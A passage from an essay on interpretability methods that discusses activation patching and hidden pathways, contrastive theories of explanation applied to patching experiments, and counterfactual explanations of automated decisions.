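|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
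| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC after projection onto nearby natural activations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance to the nearest natural activation was often worse than guessing at telling wrong-route successes from genuine ones. On the pronoun task it scored at most 0.46 in every model, because wrong-route successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while the normal route often needs a larger one. Real hidden pathways may not be as sensitive, since Liu and Chen calibrated theirs to respond strongly to small overshoots.

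These results are a problem for tools that rely on distance. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents software for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The software measures how far a patched activation is from natural ones using Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how natural activations vary together. It labels a distant patch harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. Researchers mostly draw conclusions from patches with large effects, and the label for those patches depends only on distance.

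*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares interventions at two neighbouring positions in the text. The interventions moved activations about equally far at both positions, but only those at one position strongly affected the model's stated confidence. This control makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, though a hidden pathway specific to that position would still fit the result.

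HPC did much better on the first three versions. This is partly by design, since forcing a planted unit back to its natural value of zero nearly switches it off. On the fourth version, which is a harder test, HPC scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. First projecting later activations onto nearby natural ones raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but no measure was reliable on Qwen's pronoun task.

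### How often do real models have them?

Liu and Chen found that DAS tends to use hidden pathways. When they trained it on models containing the first three versions, between 81% and 100% of its successes on the pronoun task went through the planted units. On the verb task, the share was between under 1% and 7% in GPT-2 small, where the natural signal is strong, and between 47% and 76% in Qwen. In GPT-2 small, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share on the pronoun task from nearly 100% to under 5%, while DAS still succeeded on 87–89% of examples.

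They then applied HPC to the four models without planted pathways, counting a success as suspect if its score exceeded 1. For full patches, average-difference patches and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and Pythia were suspect, and none in Qwen were.

They also ran a restricted version of DAS that cannot use the direction ordinary DAS finds or the main directions in which activations vary. With only one main direction excluded, it succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, and none of those successes was suspect. In Qwen, 49 of its 154 successes on the verb task were suspect, and all 49 came from patches at the last word of the prompt. Excluding four main directions gave almost the same result, but excluding 32 left only 2 suspect successes out of 55.

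Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates because, without planted units, they cannot confirm which route produced the answer. Later layers may also compensate when HPC forces neurons into range, as in self-repair, which can make a patch look more dependent on unusual activity than it is. The low rates elsewhere are also limited evidence, because in models with planted pathways the same threshold detected 80–94% of wrong-route successes in the first three versions but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range. HPC also covers only feed-forward neurons at the last position, so it would miss a route through attention. The results suggest that Wu and colleagues were right to doubt that ordinary patches often succeed through plainly unnatural activity, but they do not show how often patches succeed through unusual combinations of normal activity.

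### Must the altered state be one the network can reach?

Woodward allows physically impossible interventions, as long as we can work out what would follow from them. One might therefore add a natural-state condition, under which an intervention shows how a system works only if the system could have reached the resulting state on its own. This would exclude the patch to (3, 2, 1), and it fits researchers' usual interest in how a model behaves on real inputs. The results with DAS also support the condition, because they show that an optimiser rewarded only for producing the right output will take the easiest route, whether or not the model uses it.

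But the condition would also exclude good experiments. Interventions are informative because they break correlations that hold when nobody intervenes. In the small network, h₁ and h₃ are equal on every input, so a researcher has to make them differ to find out which one matters, for example by patching h₃ alone to get (1, 0, 5). No input produces that state either, but the output of 5 shows that h₃ is the unit that carries the input. Woodward's experimenter also breaks a correlation when she nails the barometer at "high" on a day of low pressure.

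Almost every patch also combines activations from two different inputs. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) shows that the measured effect of a component therefore depends partly on the states of the other components. In GPT-2's circuit for choosing between names, this hides some components and exaggerates the importance of others. Strictly requiring patches to produce only natural states would avoid the problem, but it would also rule out most of these experiments.

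A weaker condition would apply to the route instead of the state. It would require the effect to pass through later activity of a kind that occurs naturally when the network gives the same answer. HPC tests roughly this condition. Patching h₃ passes because it leaves h₂ at 0, its only natural value, while patching the sum fails because it raises h₂ to 2. I think this condition belongs in the standard for explaining a model's normal behaviour, not in the definition of a cause. The connection from h₂ to the output is real, and someone could use it to control the network.

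Even the weaker condition depends on which inputs count as natural. A unit that is inactive on a few thousand benchmark prompts may be active on other text, in which case a patch that uses it does reveal something about the model. The condition also depends on the choice of variables. If we describe the small network by a, b and c instead of its three units, patching the sum changes (1, 1, 1) to (5, 1, 1). Each value is within its natural range, so the same patch now meets the condition. Makelov and colleagues would reply that a model's own components are the right units, because attention heads and feed-forward layers do different kinds of work. But the interventionist account does not supply this claim about how the network is organised.

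## The contrastive account and the contrasts in a patching experiment

On the contrastive account, an explanation answers a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", where P (the fact) happened and Q (the foil) did not. For example, a barn burns down after someone drops a cigarette in the hay. The cigarette and the oxygen in the air both pass Woodward's test, since removing either would have prevented the fire, but most people would cite only the cigarette. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) takes this example from Germund Hesslow, who held that people want to know why this barn burned when others did not. The other barns had oxygen too, so oxygen does not explain the difference.

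One event can therefore need different explanations for different people. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton considers a famine in India. A farmer blames the drought, which explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. An official at the World Health Organization blames the government's failure to store enough food, which explains why India had a famine when other countries did not.

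Bas van Fraassen calls the set of alternatives a contrast class. His example is "Why did Adam eat the apple?", which *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) discusses at length. This could mean why he ate the apple instead of throwing it away, why he chose the apple over other fruit, or why Adam rather than Satan ate it. "He was hungry" may answer the first question but not the second. When GPT-2 small continues a sentence with "Mary", the widest contrast class contains the other tokens in its vocabulary, about 50,000 in all.

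### Three models of contrast

On what Lipton calls the exclusion model, we explain why P rather than Q happened by explaining P and pointing out that P ruled out Q. The model fails when P and Q could both have happened. Suppose Smith has paresis, a brain disease that untreated syphilis can cause, and Jones does not. Smith's paresis did not protect Jones, but if only Smith had syphilis, we can still explain why Smith rather than Jones fell ill.

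David Lewis proposed explaining why P happened rather than Q by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. For example, Lewis visited Monash University in Australia in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash had invited him, and that invitation would not have caused a visit to Oxford. His wish to see friends does not explain the choice, because he had friends in both places.

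Lipton objects that too many causes count as explanations under Lewis's model. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the invitation from Monash would no longer explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. It would still count as an explanation under the model, because it would not have caused a visit to Oxford. Talking about invitations in general doesn't help. If Lewis only goes where he is invited, a visit to Oxford would also have had an invitation among its causes, so the good explanation would no longer count in the case where only Monash invited him.

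Lipton's own proposal, the difference condition, is to cite a cause of P that had no counterpart in the events that led to Q not happening. He models it on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which a scientist looks for what differs between a case where an effect occurs and a similar case where it doesn't. The table applies the three models to the examples above.

| Proposed explanation | Does it explain the contrast? | Exclusion | Lewis | Difference |
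|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's syphilis, when Jones had none | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Smith's syphilis, when Jones had it too | No | No | Yes | No |
| Monash's invitation, when Oxford sent none | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monash's invitation, when Oxford sent one too | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Friends at Monash, with friends at Oxford too | No | Yes | No | No |

### What the difference condition leaves open

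Lipton admits that his condition is too simple as it stands. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that absence has no bearing on why he chose Monash over Oxford. The condition needs a rule for deciding which absent event corresponds to the cause, and Lipton doesn't supply one.

In activation patching, the architecture determines which activations correspond. A head's activation on the clean prompt corresponds to the same head's activation, at the same position, on the corrupted prompt. This requires the two prompts to have the same number of tokens. The rule matches only individual components, so it doesn't determine what corresponds to a variable that the network represents across several of them.

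Lipton also asks how broadly we may describe a cause. The prompts that end "John gave a drink to" and "Mary gave a drink to" both repeat a name, but they differ in whether "John" occurs twice. The same feature of the clean prompt therefore explains the answer when we describe it as the repetition of "John", but not when we describe it as the repetition of a name.

Another question is which differences to cite when there are several. Miller imagines a program that classifies insects and spiders. A bee and a fly both have six legs and five eyes, but the bee has four wings and a sting, while the fly has two wings and no sting. Miller's definition collects all the relevant differences, so the explanation of why the program answered "bee" rather than "fly" cites both the number of wings and the sting. *Why this and not that?* (2025) presents a logical framework, partly inspired by Lipton, and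 looks for the shortest answer that states what the cases share, what makes the actual case P, and what would have made it Q. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) argues that the best contrastive explanation cannot be defined in general, because the explanations of P and Q may have nothing in common.

In Miller's program, citing only the wings would be a mistake. The program outputs "unknown" for any combination of features not on its list, so it would not classify an image with two wings and a sting as a fly. Similarly, a patch can remove a model's preference for "Mary" without making it prefer "John".

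### Do contrastive questions reduce to ordinary ones?

Van Fraassen holds that every request for an explanation is contrastive. Gijsbers counts Woodward on the same side, because Woodward asks why a variable has one value rather than another. Other philosophers have tried to reduce contrastive questions to ordinary ones:

- **Dennis Temple and John Carroll** treat "P rather than Q" as "P and not Q", and would explain each half separately.
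- **David-Hillel Ruben** adds that P must be relevant to Q's absence, for instance by preventing Q.
- **Michael Strevens** asks for an explanation of P and a model of the likeliest way for Q to have happened. The actual events that contradict this model must all be causes of P.
- **Christopher Hitchcock** asks for an explanation of P on the assumption that either P or Q happened.

Lipton replies that a contrastive question can be easier to answer than the ordinary one. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went to see *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all. Carroll insists that the preference does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers answers with the example of a man who keeps sticking a knife in his hand and says that putting his hand in a fire would hurt more. The man's answer may explain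 why he chose the knife over the fire, but hardly why he is stabbing himself.

Hitchcock's proposal escapes this objection, because assuming that Lipton saw one of the two plays removes the need to explain why he went out. It also describes exactly what the logit difference measures. If d is the logit difference, then

P(Mary, given Mary or John) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

Explaining the logit difference therefore doesn't explain why the next word should be a name, just as Lipton's taste in plays doesn't explain why he went out.

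Gijsbers concludes that a contrastive explanation is a fragment of a full explanation, which would include everything that made a difference to P. Paul Humphreys had objected that someone can ask why a sample of copper burned green without thinking of another colour. Gijsbers accepts that such questions exist, but thinks that anyone who refuses every contrast is asking for the full explanation, which nobody can ever give. He considers the remaining dispute merely verbal. Researchers can get closer to a full explanation of a network than of burning copper, since they can record every activation and change any of them. But the result would be the kind of list that Lillicrap and Kording found unhelpful, so in practice they still have to choose a fragment.

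### Two contrasts in one experiment

Lipton's condition works best when there are two actual cases to compare, such as Smith and Jones. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but no second thermometer is involved. Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, argues against Lipton that a fact and its foil must always exclude each other. Miller, drawing on later work by Ylikoski, treats the two cases as different kinds of question:

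- **"Why P rather than Q?"** concerns one situation. P happened in it, and Q is an alternative that did not.
- **"Why P here but Q there?"** concerns two situations. P happened in one and Q in the other.

A patching experiment contains both. The logit difference fixes the foil of the first question: on the clean prompt, why does the model favour "Mary" rather than "John"? The corrupted prompt fixes the foil of the second: why does the model favour "Mary" here, but "John" when Mary gives the drink? The two foils are easy to confuse because both are "John", but a researcher can change either without changing the other. She could keep the two prompts and measure the probability of "Mary", which contrasts "Mary" with every other token. Or she could keep the logit difference and choose another corrupted prompt.

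The patch adds a contrast between causes. The researcher asks how a head's clean activation, rather than its activation on the corrupted prompt, contributed to "Mary" rather than "John". Gijsbers suggests that such doubly contrastive questions might be the only ones with complete answers. He points out that people rarely ask them because they seldom know in advance which cause to name. The researcher avoids this difficulty by asking about all 144 heads in turn.

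### When the giver is Mary, and when it is Anna

The clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" still leaves one name repeated. If "Anna" is used instead, no name is repeated and the sentence gives the model little reason to prefer Mary or John. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this second kind of change for finding components that respond to the repetition itself.

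Suppose a network contains three components. A repetition detector outputs r = 1 if any name occurs twice and 0 otherwise. A name signal outputs n = 1 if the repeated name is "John", −1 if it is "Mary" and 0 if no name is repeated. A third component adds 3 to the logit of every name whenever the sentence calls for a name. The logit difference is 4 × r × n, which is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 when Mary gives the drink and 0 when Anna does.

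The table shows the logit difference on the clean prompt after the researcher replaces one component's activation with its value from a corrupted prompt.

| Component replaced | Value from "Mary gave" | Value from "Anna gave" |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition detector | 4 | 0 |
| Name signal | −4 | 0 |
| Component that raises all names | 4 | 4 |

With "Mary gave", the repetition detector seems to do nothing, because it has the same activation on both prompts. With "Anna gave", replacing it removes the preference for "Mary" completely. Patching in the other direction would still miss this effect, because restoring only the detector in the "Anna gave" run leaves n at 0. Recovery scores from the two experiments are also not directly comparable, since a score of 0.5 stands for 4 units of logit difference with "Mary gave" but only 2 with "Anna gave".

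The third component has no effect in either column, and the researcher has to change both foils to detect one. If she measured "Mary" against "water" but kept these prompts, replacing the component's activation would have no effect, because it is the same on all of them. If she used a corrupted prompt that ends "gave a drink of" but kept the logit difference between the names, the component's effects on the two names would cancel. When she changes both foils, replacing the component lowers the logit of "Mary" relative to "water" by 3.

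Results from GPT-2 small fit this pattern. Its circuit for this task includes two heads that Wang and colleagues identified as detecting repeated names. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the giver for the other name, they detected neither head on any of three measures. When they added noise to the giver's embedding, which obscures the repetition, they detected one head by its effect on probability. They counted a head only if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, so they may have missed smaller effects of the swap.

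The choice of word to corrupt also affected how many of the three main heads that copy the right name to the output were found. Swapping the giver's name revealed only one of them, while replacing the first two names with random ones revealed all three with almost every version of the method.

### Evidence that the foil matters

In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) had already varied the first foil, the alternative word, without looking inside the model. They studied which words in a prompt influence the next one. GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Standard methods usually rank the last word as the most influential. Here that is "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing" but doesn't favour "barking" over other such verbs. When they asked why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", the word "dog" stood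 out, and when the alternative was "walking", "stop" did.

One of their methods erases a word and subtracts the effect on the foil from the effect on the actual prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that erasing "from" lowers the scores of "barking" and "crying" by 5 each, while erasing "dog" lowers the score of "barking" by 2 and leaves "crying" unchanged. The ordinary method then scores "from" at 5 and "dog" at 2, whereas the contrastive method scores them at 0 and 2.

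Yin and Neubig checked such explanations on sentences where grammar determines which earlier word should matter. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" is the reason for "themselves" rather than "herself". Contrastive methods generally gave the right word more weight than ordinary methods, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between that word and the prediction.

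They then asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had favoured, and collected 4,000 answers.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient-based, ordinary | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient-based, contrastive | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
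| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Students were about 1.5 percentage points more accurate with contrastive explanations than with ordinary ones. Yin and Neubig report that the difference is statistically significant, but it is small, and the students still did little better than chance when GPT-2 was wrong. The task also favoured contrastive explanations, because the students had to choose between the two words those explanations compared.

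A clearer result came from grouping foils by the explanations they produced. For the word "black", one group consisted mainly of other colours, and another contained words such as "Asian", "Chinese" and "English". The model seems to use different parts of a text when choosing "black" over "white" than when choosing it over "Chinese", much as van Fraassen's contrast classes would suggest.

Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, varied the second foil, the corrupted input. They studied ESM-3, a model trained on protein sequences, which are chains of amino acids. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, sometimes with small differences. The researchers hid one amino acid in one copy, and the model filled it in, largely by consulting the other copy. To find the components responsible, they corrupted that other copy in four ways:

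- replacing each amino acid with a biochemically similar one
- replacing half of them with very dissimilar ones
- shuffling their order
- hiding them all

For each kind of corruption, Pomerants and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that kept at least 85% of the model's performance when all other components received corrupted activations. Substituting similar amino acids gave the smallest sets, and the larger sets from the other methods contained most of the same components. A set found with one kind of corruption worked about as well with another. At the level of single neurons, shuffling recovered 83% of the neurons found by substituting similar amino acids. They conclude that the choice of corruption affects the size of a circuit more than it affects the underlying mechanism.

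This is good evidence that details of the corrupted input need not matter much. But all four corruptions destroy the match between the two copies, so with each of them we are asking why the model finds the amino acid when there is a repeat but not when there isn't. We ask one question when we change the giver to Mary and a different one when we change it to Anna, and the protein results give no reason to expect the same components in both cases.

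### Comparing a network with itself

Lipton remarks that the ideal experiment would compare "an instance with itself". This would mean comparing Smith with himself in a world where he never developed paresis. Nobody can observe such a world, so Jones serves as a substitute.

The question about Smith alone is also vague. To answer it, we reason backwards from a different outcome to what must have been different earlier, and an outcome can usually fail to happen in many ways. If Johnson had not won a race, it might have been because he had trained less or because any of his rivals had run faster. Lipton thinks a foil reduces the vagueness in two ways. It specifies what happens instead, for example that Johnson loses to Christie. It also fixes part of the past, because we hold constant whatever the two cases share, including similarities we don't know about.

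A patching experiment has two foils. The logit difference narrows the question by replacing "not Mary" with "John". The corrupted prompt holds constant everything the two sentences have in common, such as the store, the drink and the order in which the names first appear.

Comparing a patched run with an unpatched run of the same prompt comes much closer to Lipton's ideal than any comparison of two patients could, though the patched run still needs the second prompt as a source of activations. It is as if the researcher could give Smith one item from Jones's medical history and see whether he fell ill. She also works forwards, from a changed cause to its effect, so she learns what the model would have predicted if a head had behaved differently, but not which head would have behaved differently if the model had predicted "John".

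The result also holds only for the state the rest of the network was in, so even an exact comparison of a network with itself may not show what the same head would do in another context. In the invented network, changing the name signal from 1 to −1 lowers the logit difference by 8 while the repetition detector is on, and has no effect while it is off. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) argue in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one site at a time generally cannot show whether a head's measured effect carries over when a head in an earlier layer changes. In 171 of their 185 tests in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, the interaction that the connection between two sites predicts was over ten times more visible, in mean square, when they patched both sites together. They propose a direct test that adds the two interventions single-site patching omits.

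### Does the choice of foil make explanations subjective?

Ylikoski thinks that the question depends on who is asking, but that explanations track objective relations of dependence. In his view, many explanations that seem to compete, like the farmer's and the official's, answer different questions and complement each other. The drought and the lack of reserves were both real causes of the famine, and each would still answer its question if the farmer and the official exchanged jobs. Lipton's earlier paper, also called *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), likewise describes understanding as simply more knowledge, of both the phenomenon and its causal history.

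The same reasoning applies to patching. Once a researcher has fixed the prompts, the measure and the component, the result does not depend on her interests, and anyone with the same model can check it. A question can also be mistaken regardless of her interests. Van Fraassen points out that "why P rather than Q?" presupposes that P is true and Q is false. If the model ranks "John" above "Mary" on some prompt, there is no answer to why it ranked "Mary" higher.

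A researcher's interests do affect which question she asks, and this matters when a paper reports a result without its foils. "The repetition detector has no effect" is true of the invented network if the corrupted prompt has Mary as the giver, and false if it has Anna. If she wanted a component to look unimportant, she could choose a corrupted prompt that leaves its activation unchanged. Readers can detect this only if she states both foils, the alternative word and the alternative prompt.

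## Counterfactual examples

A counterfactual example is a second input that an algorithm finds by searching for the smallest change to the original that changes the model's output. In a patching experiment, by contrast, the researcher chooses the second prompt. If a bank refuses someone a loan, the counterfactual explanation might be "If your income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000, you would have got the loan". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people such explanations for automated decisions about them. Companies can provide these explanations without publishing the model, and people don't need to understand the model to use them.

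### Finding the smallest change

Their method looks for the input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the original input, f(x′) the model's score for the new input, y′ the desired score and d a measure of distance. The first term penalises missing the desired score, and the second penalises moving away from the original input. The algorithm raises the weight λ step by step until the score is close enough to y′.

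To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much it varies between people, and add up the results. A given change therefore counts for less in a feature that varies a lot.

Suppose a bank's score is the applicant's income minus twice her debt, both in thousands of pounds, and the bank lends if the score is at least 25. An applicant who earns 30 and owes 10 scores 30 − 2 × 10 = 10. If the MAD is 10 for income and 3 for debt, two simple changes would get her the loan:

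- raising her income to 45, at a distance of 15/10 = 1.5
- cutting her debt to 2.5, at a distance of 7.5/3 = 2.5

The search therefore changes her income. With λ = 0.01 it stops at 40, because a further rise would increase the distance by more than it would reduce the first term. With λ = 0.1 it reaches 44.5, and with λ = 1 it reaches 44.95. If other applicants' debts varied more, with a MAD of 6, cutting her debt would have a distance of only 1.25. Even with the same applicant and the same model, the search would then change her debt instead of her income.

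Wachter and colleagues used a small network that predicts law students' grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race to show how much the distance measure affects counterfactuals. They searched for the smallest change to each student's inputs that would produce an average prediction. With squared distances and no scaling, one student's counterfactual had a grade-point average of −1.6. With the MAD-weighted distance, her grade-point average stayed at 3.7 and her exam score fell from 48 to 32.4.

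For the two black students in the examples, the counterfactual changes included changing their race to white, which shows that the predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual example that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it reveals only some of what the output depends on.

### Editing text

Text allows far more possible changes than a table with a few numbers. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, used a second language model, the editor, to rewrite inputs to the classifier they wanted to explain:

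1. They masked the words that most affected the classifier's score for a label, and trained the editor to fill the gaps using the label and the remaining text.
2. To explain a prediction, they masked part of the input, gave the editor a different label and collected its suggestions.
3. They varied the share of words they masked, looking for the smallest share that changed the classifier's prediction. If nothing worked, they edited the three best suggestions again.

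The edits changed the prediction for every film review, 99% of newsgroup posts and 92–95% of reading-comprehension questions. They altered 17% to 34% of the words on average. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the edits are not strictly minimal, since part of an edit might have been enough to change the prediction.

Changing the rating in an enthusiastic review from 7/10 to 4/10 made the classifier label the review negative. To see whether this was typical, Ross and colleagues examined 902 reviews for which they had found very small edits. Ratings were among the words that these edits added or removed unusually often, which suggests that the classifier may rely on the rating alone when a review contains one.

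### Minimal sets of features

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, define a contrastive explanation as a set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction while all other features stay fixed, provided that no smaller part of the set would do. The answer to a plain "why?" question is instead a minimal set of features whose present values guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are.

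In their example, a decision tree predicts that someone will read an item if it is short and either starts a new thread or has a known author. Suppose an item is short, starts a new thread and has a known author. To change the prediction, we can change its length alone, or the thread and the author together. The "why?" answers are {length, thread} and {length, author}. (The paper gives only the first, but the second also follows from its tree.)

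Each "why?" answer is a minimal set of features that includes at least one from every contrastive explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that this always holds and that the reverse is also true, so a complete list of either kind determines the other. In the loan example, income and debt are each a contrastive explanation, so the only "why?" answer is both together. This definition does not measure how far a feature has to move, so it gives no reason to prefer income to debt.

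### Language models as editors and as subjects

Researchers have mostly stopped using these methods because they can ask a general-purpose language model to write the edits. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) lets the model try again after each failure, with feedback such as the classifier's confidence. With Llama 3.3 70B as the editor, this changed a classifier's prediction for 97.5% of news articles, compared with 64% for the best earlier method tested. The classifiers it explained were still small models from the BERT family.

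Researchers also ask language models to produce counterfactual examples for their own predictions. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, gave seven models two to four facts about a person or a house and asked, for instance, whether the person earned more than $50,000. They then asked each model to revise the facts so that its prediction would change. They had recorded the model's prediction for every possible combination of facts, so they knew the smallest revision that would change it.

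OpenAI's o3 always succeeded in changing its prediction, but on average it overshot by 16% to 50% of the dataset's full range. When it had to make a house worth over $1.5 million, it picked the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the share of revisions that worked fell from 97% to 36% on average.

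In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models and found that the share of edits that changed the model's own prediction rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its success. The difference may be due to the tasks, because replacing "terrible" with "great" can change the predicted sentiment of a film review even if the model cannot locate its own decision boundary.

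Kalyvas and colleagues also told models to identify the key evidence before editing. The edits became smaller and closer to the passages people had marked as important, but they changed the prediction less often. So an explanation can look more reasonable while being a worse guide to the model. Both studies used models much weaker than the current best, so the success rates may be out of date. A user can still check a proposed edit by running the model on it in a fresh conversation.

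### How the method fits the three accounts

A counterfactual example answers a contrastive question, and the answer changes with the foil. Ross and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?", whose answer is "the drawer". Deleting "not" would explain why the answer isn't "on the bed", and changing "clean" to "dirty" would explain why it isn't "in the laundry hamper". Each edit identifies a difference between the actual case and one in which the foil occurs, much as Lipton's difference condition requires, although the second case is constructed. Unlike patching, the search for an edit works backwards, from a different output to an input that would produce it.

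Changing an input and rerunning the model is an intervention in Woodward's sense. Researchers do the same when they replay a real incident with an altered prompt. But White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, argue that Woodward's account of explanation also requires a generalisation about how the output depends on the input. Suppose a bank refuses a man who earns $32,000 and tells him that $35,000 would have been enough. This counterfactual doesn't show whether income has no effect until it reaches $35,000, or whether the model would accept $34,000 if he also enrolled on an MBA.

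White and d'Avila Garcez propose adding an equation that approximates the model near the case being explained, and using counterfactual examples to test it. In one case, a network gave a person a 26% probability of earning over $50,000. Changing the person's status to married raised this to 57%, while their equation predicted 61%. They concede that an accurate equation may be too complicated for a bank's customers. Their title overstates the problem a little, since even one counterfactual example correctly answers one what-if question. However, it doesn't tell the applicant what would happen at any other income.

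Counterfactual examples fall furthest short of the mechanistic account of explanation, because they depend only on which outputs go with which inputs. For instance, the network that finds the larger of two numbers by halving a total has the same counterfactual examples as one that compares the numbers and picks the larger. Wachter and colleagues consider this an advantage, because they want explanations that avoid the model's internal workings.

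### Many changes would do

The applicant could have got her loan with a higher income, a smaller debt or some combination of the two. All of these statements are true of the model, so the difficulty is choosing among them. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) finds that ten algorithms give widely varying counterfactuals for one credit applicant. According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), methods disagree especially when they optimise for different qualities, such as closeness to the original input or resemblance to real data.

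A bank could therefore pick the explanation that suits it. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that such explanations give decision makers unchecked power. Suppose the applicant owes £2,500 but the bank has mistakenly recorded £10,000. If it tells her only that she should have earned £45,000, she has no reason to check its record of her debt.

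Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several varied examples. This makes it more likely that one mentions the debt, but the bank still decides which to include. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) proposes letting people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions. The applicant could then enter her true debt and see that the model approves the loan.

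### When the smallest change means nothing to people

In image recognition, the smallest change to the pixels that changes a classifier's label is often an adversarial perturbation, which people can barely see. Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name".

Suppose an image classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by 0.05 or −0.05 and adds up the results. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score changes the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5. The squared distance from the original image is 10,000 × 0.01² = 1. Changing one pixel by 1 gives the same squared distance but changes the score by only 0.05. A search that minimises squared distance will therefore spread tiny changes over the whole image.

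One remedy is to use a distance that favours changing few features, such as the MAD-weighted distance. Another is to require a realistic result, as Ross and colleagues do by aiming for edits that read like natural text. Wachter and colleagues thought the method needed more research before anyone could rely on it for images.

But an adversarial perturbation is still a true answer about the model, because the model's output does depend on patterns that people don't notice. An engineer who wants to know how easily someone could fool the classifier needs that answer. As with patched activations, whether to insist on realistic cases depends on what the explanation is for.

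### The model's input and the world

Typing a higher income into the bank's system changes only that number, but actually earning more may change others too. If the only job that pays £45,000 requires the applicant to borrow £5,000 for a car, her score becomes 45 − 2 × 15 = 15 and the bank refuses her again. White and d'Avila Garcez report a proposal by Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues to search instead for the least demanding set of actions, using a causal model of the person's circumstances. This is difficult because, as its proponents admit, the true causal model is rarely known.

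Wachter and colleagues reply that people can use counterfactual examples to check their records for mistakes, and that one number can be wrong while another is right. This reply works for questions about a past decision, because the model accepts any combination of inputs, but it does not work for advice. *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) distinguishes the model that makes the prediction from the causal model of the world, and a counterfactual example by itself describes only the model that makes the prediction.

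Advice can also fail because the bank replaces its model while the applicant is still looking for a better job. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) notes that counterfactual examples for one model often fail on other models with similar accuracy.

### Contesting a decision

Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contesting a past one. A student who learns that her predicted grade would be higher if she were white can't change her race, but she can use this information to challenge the prediction. To contest a decision, a person needs enough information to demand that it be revoked, but doesn't need to know how the model works inside.

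In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the EU's data protection regulation gives her a right to an explanation, mainly so that she can contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this right, but the national court could find it sufficient to tell her the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result.

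Huang and Grote are less optimistic, because counterfactual examples are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation, and the burden of finding them falls on the person affected. One person's example also cannot show whether a model treats a whole group unfairly. Wachter and colleagues themselves think large-scale statistics are better for that.

Some complaints depend on why a feature matters. Suppose changing only the applicant's postcode would have got her the loan. This shows the postcode made a difference, which may be all she needs if the bank had promised not to use it. If she suspects that the network uses the postcode to infer her ethnicity, the example can't confirm it, because the network might instead be estimating the value of her home. Finding out would require investigating what the network computes from the postcode.

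## The mechanistic account of explanation

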